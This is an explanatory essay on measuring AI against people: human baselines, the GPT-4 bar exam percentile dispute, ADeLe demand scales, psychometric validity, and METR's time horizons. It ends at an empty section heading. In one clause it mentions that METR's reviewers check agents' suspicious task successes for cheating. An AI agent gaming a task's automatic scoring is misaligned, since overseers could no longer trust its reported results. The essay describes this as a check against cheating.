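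Abilities that occur together in people may also occur separately in machines. People read with their eyes or fingers, but language models receive text directly, so they can understand a page of it even if they are poor at seeing. Burnell and colleagues therefore list text perception separately from vision. They also note that some AI systems have abilities that people don't, such as sensing distance with lasers or producing images directly. Improvements in those abilities have no obvious place on a human profile.

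Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, because processing speed is one of the broad human abilities. Burnell and colleagues think speed should be measured but leave it off their list of faculties, since a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. A developer could raise a model's speed score by buying faster chips, without improving any of its other abilities. The lists also differ in that Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate category for mathematics but not for metacognition, while Burnell and colleagues do the reverse. Both teams started from research on human thinking, so that research evidently isn't enough to determine a single list.

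These objections have reasonable answers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent decades developing tests that separate one ability from another. Burnell and colleagues describe their list as a starting point, and accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have others. They also define faculties by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. The objection about factor analysis applies less to their list, because they also drew on brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studying a patient who has lost an ability can show what it was for, even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

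These answers are good enough for judging whether AI matches people. A list of human abilities is the natural choice for that, and a machine with other abilities still has to match the human ones. The answers are less convincing if we want the profile to predict how a system will perform at work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real-world tasks. For example, a system that can't store new memories should fail at jobs that last for months. If such systems did those jobs well by keeping written notes, their memory scores would measure a difference from people but wouldn't predict whether they could do the work.

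## Which people, tested under what conditions

Claiming that a system outperforms 60% of adults at memory tasks requires testing adults on those tasks. A human baseline is the score of a particular sample of people on a test that AI systems also take. Most claims that a model is "superhuman" or "below human level" rest on such a baseline. The same model can score above one baseline and below another because the people tested or their working conditions were different.

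### How a baseline is made

Researchers get a human baseline by giving people the tasks and averaging their scores, which they then compare with the model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what readers need to know about the baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why.

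Most reports leave much of this out. A 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues, as summarized in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), found that small samples, convenience samples (whoever was easiest to recruit), different test items for people and models, and missing error bars were all common. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 reports introducing benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but the reports don't give enough detail to check.

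The result of a comparison can depend on which people were tested, under what conditions, and how many there were. Suppose five people average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such people runs from about 70% to 90%. A model that scores 86% beats the average of those five but may still score below that wider average. Adding more questions wouldn't narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only five people.

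A model can look better than it is when some of the people it is compared with don't try. Suppose careful people get 90% on an exam with four options per question, but one participant in ten clicks at random and gets 25%. The human average drops to 83.5%, so a model that gets 86% appears to beat people even though it did worse than the careful ones. A fixed fee for finishing encourages random clicking, since people earn more per hour by hurrying. Paying a bonus for right answers should help, and so do questions that check attention. Kang and colleagues put eight such checks in their online test, and 84 of the 100 participants passed all of them.

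People's time is expensive, so researchers often give them only some of the questions that the model answers, as Kelly and colleagues did with Humanity's First Exam. If those questions are easier than the rest, people will look better than they should. Tools such as search engines can also raise both people's and models' scores.

### The same pictures, four sets of conditions

Kang and colleagues measured how much the conditions matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Each participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for eye movements, and looked at others for as long as they liked. In both cases, the question sometimes came before the image and sometimes after it. The researchers also tested 20 models on the same questions.

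| How people saw the image | People's accuracy | Models that beat them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% | – |
| As long as they liked, question afterwards | 75.8% | – |
| As long as they liked, question first | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

On one benchmark, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points. The answer format mattered about as much, since restoring the original options (up to five per question) lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points on a subset of the questions.

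An 80-millisecond glimpse is not a fair comparison with a model that can process the whole image together with the question, and Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition in the table as the standard. Most of the 20 models were also small or several years old, so the count of six is weak evidence about the best current ones. But even the recommended condition did not reproduce some published baselines. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. The participants in this study got 60.6%, probably because they could not zoom in and many details were too small to make out. Someone comparing a model with people on V* could therefore choose between two human scores 38 points apart. For most purposes the higher one is fairer, since people with a real task to do would zoom in.

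### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a comparison group concerns the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the figure in OpenAI's documents. However, an early draft of a paper by the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration".

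The claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam fits a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 were repeaters and 284 were first-timers. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups, using a July chart from Illinois and estimates made from national data by assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

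| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February test-takers | Almost 90th percentile | – | – |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for people who passed, and a table in the paper gives the 45th.)

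GPT-4's answers are the same in every row of the table. Most of the last drop comes from excluding the people who failed. If GPT-4 beats 62 of every 100 first-time takers and 31 of the 100 fail, everyone who failed is among the 62. That leaves 31 people whom GPT-4 beat out of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

The researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez's estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption, but the February group is a poor comparison with or without it, because people who have just failed an exam are a poor sample of those who take it. The choice among the other groups depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 could qualify needs only the pass mark. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer should compare GPT-4 with people who passed, and should probably care most about the essays,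 which are closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions. Martínez also questioned how the original researchers had graded those essays, so even the 15th percentile may be too high.

The test conditions were also unequal. People take the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had read an enormous amount of legal text in training, which Martínez compares to taking an open-book exam. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers also study for years beforehand, but no lawyer can recall as much of what they have read.

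### Scales based on what a task demands

Percentiles from two exams are hard to compare when different people took each one. Romero and colleagues want to solve this by measuring everything against the world's whole population. They build on ADeLe, a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

ADeLe rates each test question on 18 scales by what answering it requires. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Levels run from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 and above. In a classic puzzle, Anne secretly moves Sally's marble, and the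 test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. That question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would be very expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 of them, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. They compared its ratings on a sample with those that five people had agreed on. The rank correlation was high, averaging 0.86 across the scales.

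A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its accuracy on the questions used was 62%. If testers added many more copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40% but its ability would still be 4.3. This is an advantage over benchmark scores, which depend on how many hard questions their makers included. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* also prefers ADeLe's separate scales to METR's time horizons, which reduce every kind of difficulty to a single number. Those time horizons also depend on which people were tested, since the working times come from a particular group of skilled workers.

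The scales also help predict where a model will fail. If a question demands level 4 on some ability and the model is at level 2, the model will probably get it wrong, however strong it is elsewhere. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that such predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure needs a comparison, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of its answers right. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with other ways of predicting success, and its advantage was clearest on unfamiliar kinds of task.

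### Measuring against everyone in the world

ADeLe's levels describe tasks, and by themselves they don't show how many people could do a task at level 3. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that each level makes success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues tested this in several steps:

1. They collected questions that people had already answered in five large or well-documented tests, leaving out any that needed a picture.
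2. A language model rated each question on the ADeLe scales.
3. Language models estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.
4. The researchers converted that share into a level of difficulty.
5. They checked how quickly success became rarer as the rated demand rose, separately for each group of abilities.

The human data came from very different groups:

| Test | Who took it | Questions used |
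| --- | --- | --- |
| PISA 2009 (school skills) | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 (mathematics and science) | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | Nearly 97,000 people in the original sample, mostly students, about three-quarters of them in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank (timed reasoning) | 168,415 people from a British study of adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
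| ReliabilityBench (sums, word puzzles, geography, science) | 189 people in the United States and Britain | 401 |

One PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute and asks for his walking speed. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. Romero and colleagues gave a language model the question, the correct answer, a description of the pupils and the 19% success rate, and asked what share of people worldwide would succeed under similar exam conditions. The model had to allow for things like age, access to schooling, forgetting and poor health. The researchers put such questions to five language models, each in 27 wordings.

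If p is the share of the world's people who would succeed, the level of the question is

L = −log_B(p)

where the base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2.

The reference group matters a great deal on this scale. Suppose 30% of the people who took a test solved a question, but only 3% of the world's people would. The question's level is −log₁₀(0.30) = 0.52 measured against the test-takers and −log₁₀(0.03) = 1.52 measured against the world. A model that solves such questions half the time would therefore be a full level higher when measured against the world than against the test-takers.

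Equal steps on this scale have a definite meaning, which is not true of most benchmarks. But they measure how rare an ability is among people, and rarity may not be proportional to anything else we care about. The scale also ends where human ability does. With B = 10 and about 8 billion people, a question that exactly one living person could answer is at level 9.9. If nobody could answer it, p is zero and the formula gives no finite level. The scale therefore can't distinguish a model that just surpasses every mathematician from one that is far better.

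### How good is the calibration?

The rule that each level makes success ten times rarer is badly wrong for some abilities. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each group of scales. The last column below is calculated from that base, since level 5 is four steps above level 1.

| Scale | Estimated base B | How much rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 32 | About a million times |
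| Attention | 17 | About 87,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times |

Level 4 in knowledge is therefore not comparable to level 4 in quantitative reasoning, although they look the same on an uncalibrated profile. Some of the estimates are unreliable. For understanding other minds, for example, higher-level questions were estimated to be easier, probably because the tests contained so few of them.

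Romero and colleagues report that, after calibration, current AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in their other abilities. This is plausible, since language models are trained on far more text than any person has read. If a system had similar uncalibrated levels in knowledge and reasoning, calibration would also place its knowledge higher, because the knowledge scale has a higher base, meaning that success becomes rarer much faster on it. But metacognition and attention have higher bases than knowledge, so the bases alone can't establish the finding. It also depends on the levels of particular AI systems, which the paper doesn't tabulate.

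The main weakness is that the world's success rates are estimates made by language models. No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the estimates can't be checked directly. Romero and colleagues instead checked a smaller extrapolation. They told a model how one subgroup had done, such as younger people or pupils in one country, and asked it for the success rate of everyone who took the test.

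| Test | Average error of the models' estimates | Average error if the subgroup's rate is left unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | – |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR the language models clearly helped. On TIMSS two of the five models had slightly smaller errors than they would have had by repeating the subgroup's rate, and the other three did worse. All five ranked the questions less accurately than the unadjusted rates did. The estimates were also much better for some countries than for others. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues present this as a useful measure of cultural distance, but it seems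 more worrying than that, because most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

Even the small errors on ICAR matter for hard questions. At base 10, if the models' estimate is that 50% of people would succeed and the truth is 53%, the level changes by less than 0.03. If the estimate is 3% and the truth is 6%, the level changes by 0.30, and if the truth is 0.3%, it changes by a whole level. People most want to know how AI compares on rare abilities. Only one person in 100,000 could answer a question at level 5, so even a sample as large as ICAR's would contain, on average, only one such person.

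Using language models this way could bias the comparison in either direction. A model that overestimated how much ordinary people know would make questions look easier than they are, and so make AI look less exceptional. An underestimate would have the opposite effect, and without a better sample of people we can't tell which way any error runs. Romero and colleagues reasonably reply that their extrapolations can be evaluated and improved as more human data becomes available. For now, the method is more convincing as evidence that existing scales are badly aligned than as a source of exact levels.

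Whether the reference group should be everyone in the world is also debatable. That group includes babies and people with dementia, so "human level" would be easier to reach than if the standard were healthy, educated adults. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this, but they compare their reference population to the definition of the metre, which doesn't have to be natural as long as everyone uses the same one. Once the scale is fixed, researchers can place any group on it, such as nurses or 15-year-olds, and compare a model with that group. This is a good defence of the scale, but anyone who says "human level" still has to say which group they mean.

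### Failures that come from the test

Giving people and machines the same questions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam out of nerves. Researchers routinely allow for this with people, but much less often with language models. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure must mean it lacks the ability being tested.

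One example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the verb must agree with a noun far away. An earlier study found that people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

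The form of the question can also hide what a model is able to do. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better by the second method, because it tests their grasp of grammar without also asking them to judge it. Too little computation can also hide ability, since a model that answers immediately may fail a problem that it solves when allowed to reason first. The harness matters too, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

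Test conditions can become an excuse for every failure, and it can be hard to settle whether they really explain one, as a dispute about analogies shows. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. This seemed to show that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible, because people can glance back at the scrambled alphabet, which makes the counting much easier for them.

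An explanation like this is credible if removing the supposed obstacle restores the performance, as it did in Lampinen's study. If nobody can say what would restore it, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the ability. How to treat the failure also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reason by analogy should give it a tool for counting. An employer who needs the model to do both, and can't provide the tool, should include the failure in the assessment.

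Researchers can make the same mistake about people. The participants scored 60.6% on V* because they couldn't enlarge the picture, not because they couldn't recognize small objects. A researcher who took that score as evidence that models had surpassed human vision would be blaming people's eyesight for a limit of the screen.

### Successes reached in an unhuman way

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from a person's. A model that has learned a procedure for correctly adding any two numbers can add, even if people do it another way. The method does have to work on new cases, though, and a model that had only memorized a large table of sums would fail on any sum not in the table.

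They argue that human abilities are a good place to start looking but shouldn't be a requirement for machines. If we defined an ability partly by how the human brain produces it, no machine could ever have it, and testing would be pointless. They are responding to the objection that human thought is the only proper yardstick, because people are the only clear example of thinking with language and because models learned from human text.

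This seems right for judging what a system can do, but it is harder to apply than it sounds, because we rarely know what method a model uses or which cases that method works for. Unfamiliar methods justify more testing, particularly of unusual cases such as very long numbers, because we can infer less from a few correct sums by a model than from the same sums by a person.

### Does the test measure the same thing?

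Others worry about the opposite mistake, crediting machines with human abilities because they do well on human tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm. Neither a reading of zero nor a reading of 70 would mean what it means for a person.

Their argument comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Psychologists calibrate each test on a sample of the population it is meant for. A simple model of a person's score on question i is

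X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait that the test is supposed to measure, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects it, α_i is a constant for that question and ε_i is random error. To compare two groups, the test needs measurement invariance. This means that members of either group with the same ξ must have the same chances of giving each answer. A mathematics problem in difficult English fails this requirement if one group reads English poorly, because two equally good mathematicians could get different scores. A model that has memorized a question's answer fails it too. Its score on the question no longer depends on its reasoning ability, so λ_i is close to zero for the model but not for people.

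Sühr and colleagues' clearest example is a personality questionnaire. Suppose a model rates its agreement with every statement 5 out of 5, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 1, so the two average 3, close to the human average. Researchers could conclude that the model has a typical human personality when it has only agreed with everything. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) adds that reversing the order of the questions, which hardly affects people, can substantially change a model's answers.

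Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that most theories of testing treat a person's mistakes as random, so a longer test gives a more accurate score. But a model's mistakes often depend systematically on the wording of the question, the settings or the earlier conversation, and such errors don't average out. If the usual wording lowers a model's score by five points, a test with 10,000 questions worded that way will be five points too low, and its narrow error bars will be misleading.

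The argument is weaker against tests of ability than against personality questionnaires, because ability tests have right answers. If a model answers 90% of a set of physics questions correctly and physicists answer 70%, the model did better on those questions, whatever either score measures. But inferring that the model understands physics better, or that it would do better in a laboratory, requires measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a Wyoming judge who sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The lawyers could not have used a bar exam score to estimate how likely the system was to invent cases.

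Romero and colleagues cite work showing that on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, measures of difficulty that predict people's errors also predict those of language models. This counts against the view that people and models can't be measured on the same scale at all. But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The categories of Humanity's First Exam that were hardest for people were mostly easier for models, even if the way Kelly and colleagues selected questions exaggerated the reversal.

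Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the models' accuracies changed but their order hardly did. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a person's place relative to a model on one task may not carry over to another. They propose developing new tests around traits on which AI systems differ. That should improve comparisons between systems, but a test designed only for machines can't show how close they are to people. Researchers need tests they have validated in both people and AI systems, and the most useful check is whether a score predicts the same later performance for a model as for a person.

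## Measuring AI by the human work it can do

If the best check on a test score is whether it predicts later performance, one option is to build the test from work tasks. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Other methods compare AI's finished projects with a professional's, or measure AI's effects on productivity, sales and jobs. All of these still measure AI against people, but an hour of work is a more definite unit than a year of schooling.

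The time horizon is the most influential of these measures. Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, considers it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The version it used for the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

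1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
2. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
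4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length, then reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here P is the chance that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the agent's time horizon. The slope α determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Fitting the curve means finding the h and α that best match the agent's successes and failures.

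METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the two figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. The pair is enough to recover the slope. An 80% chance requires α(log h − log t) to equal 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. If we take logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of times we have to halve h to reach t. Getting from 137 minutes to 25 takes 2.45 halvings, so α is about 0.565. A one-hour task is 1.19 halvings below the horizon, which gives σ(0.565 × 1.19) = σ(0.67), or a 66% chance. Other lengths work the same way:

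| Length of task for a skilled person | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
| --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5's horizon is two hours at a 50% success rate, 25 minutes at 80%, and perhaps half a minute at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could swing the result.

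### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human would need for the task. Many people mistake it for the time the agent works by itself, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models they studied, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% chance on each attempt would imply, and a task's length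 is a poor guide to whether a model will always succeed, always fail or have mixed results.

The people METR times are also newcomers to each task, with the same instructions as the agent and no history with the project. In one comparison, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outsiders at tasks from maintaining METR's code, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post that found no good vertical axis for AI progress. At that ratio, a task METR rates at two hours might take someone who knows the code 12 minutes. An employer with experienced staff should therefore assume a shorter horizon.

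METR wants tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because each can be solved separately.

Outside software, time horizons can be very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For questions about videos, the time a person needed hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. A time horizon can't summarize performance there, because a model may fail a question that takes a person ten seconds and pass one that takes ten minutes.

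### How good are the human times?

METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced this collection, reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. These tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models, so the horizons people care about most depend mainly on estimates.

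*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts imply. If the people METR recruited were fast or slow as a group by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged.

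The reported growth rate would be too low if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, which would understate the horizons of recent models compared with those of earlier ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this and asked METR for it.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on which tasks are used. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has been steadier. It was 4 hours 50 minutes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, then 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, and 4 hours 53 minutes by August. All three are well within the confidence interval, which ran from under three hours to about twelve.

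Independent measurements of horizons by groups other than METR would help. Costa collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress up to August 2026, and 52 of them came from METR's programme. Those 52 share tasks, scoring and a statistical model, so a flaw in any of these would affect them all.

### Tenfold a year, and harder to measure

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. Kinniment and colleagues report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks.

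An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months means the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported rate. The two rates are compatible because the one-hour figure is rounded and the 27-hour figure comes from a harder set of tasks. If tenfold growth continued for another year, the horizon would be 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

At this growth rate, the choice between a 50% and an 80% pass mark matters less for forecasting AI progress than for deciding whether to buy an AI system. GPT-5's time horizon is 5.5 times longer at 50% than at 80%, a gap that takes about nine months of growth to close. METR says the trends at the two levels are very similar, so an 80% pass mark mainly makes each milestone come later.

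Measuring the horizon is getting harder, though. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, because the best models failed too few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks lasting 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

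Cotra suspects that task length becomes less meaningful once tasks take several weeks, a problem that more money wouldn't solve. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But different people can usually work on parts of a month-long project at the same time, so it may be more like a collection of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the time a whole team would take.

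Her forecasts show how hard the measure has become to interpret. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised that to over 100 hours. METR's 27 hours is much closer to the first forecast, but the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, so we can't say which forecast was better.

The other difficulty is that METR scores most tasks with a program, and some of the work that matters most for automating AI research can't be scored that way. METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A horizon measured on tasks that a program can score doesn't show how far progress on them carries over to choosing a research direction, which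 is still an open question.

### Is a doubled horizon a doubled ability?

A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable, even though hours have a true zero and equal steps. The Forum post illustrates this with METR's figures for two versions of Claude released about ten weeks apart. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between them would represent more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

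Counting doublings gives a much more believable picture. The table starts from GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes.

| How to count | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes added | 289 | 426 |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 |

The argument doesn't depend on the 719-minute estimate for Opus 4.6, which may be wrong. The confidence interval began at 5.3 hours (318 minutes), and at that value Opus 4.6 was hardly an advance at all. On the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as all the progress before it. The post concedes both points. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the progress before it, and the intervals for those models were narrower. The same is true whenever a quantity more than doubles between two versions.

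In METR's formula, doubling the time horizon adds α to the log-odds of success on every task. With the slope estimated above for GPT-5, that multiplies the odds by about 1.76, so a task the model used to complete 50% of the time is now completed 64% of the time. That is a solid improvement, but few people would call it a doubling of ability.

The post's explanation for the exponential growth is about people. The time we need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty:

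time taken ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose a puzzle takes a person one minute, and each step up in difficulty multiplies the time by ten. A model that improved by one step a year would have horizons of 1, 10 and 100 minutes in successive years. Its horizon would grow tenfold a year while its ability grew at a constant rate. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this. The times are spread roughly evenly around a typical value on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person is faster by a constant factor.

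METR's results fit the same pattern. A model's horizon doubles for roughly every additional 6% of tasks it completes. By that rule, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 corresponds to a gain of about eight percentage points, which seems ordinary for a new version.

Nguyen and Fithian provide some independent support. They estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, their estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. So METR's usual chart, which gives each doubling of the horizon equal spacing, is close to a chart of ability at METR's tasks.

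Even doublings of the time horizon don't all represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one, although both are tenfold increases. They also warn that nobody knows whether the same relationship between task length and difficulty holds for tasks longer than those already tested. The horizon would overstate progress on those tasks if difficulty barely rises with length, and understate it if difficulty rises steeply.

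The best opposing argument is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much, whatever we say about its intelligence. The post says this isn't a crazy claim. But anyone who accepts it must also accept that a child who goes from learning times tables to taking a doctorate in mathematics has become many thousands of times better at mathematics. And a model could be a thousand times better than the average physicist by this measure and still be far from able to discover general relativity in 1915.

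That example also shows that the scale ends at tasks nobody can finish, because METR then has no human time to record, only an expert's guess. At the low end, the scale works much better than most human scales, because tasks of a few seconds were short enough to measure even GPT-2.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

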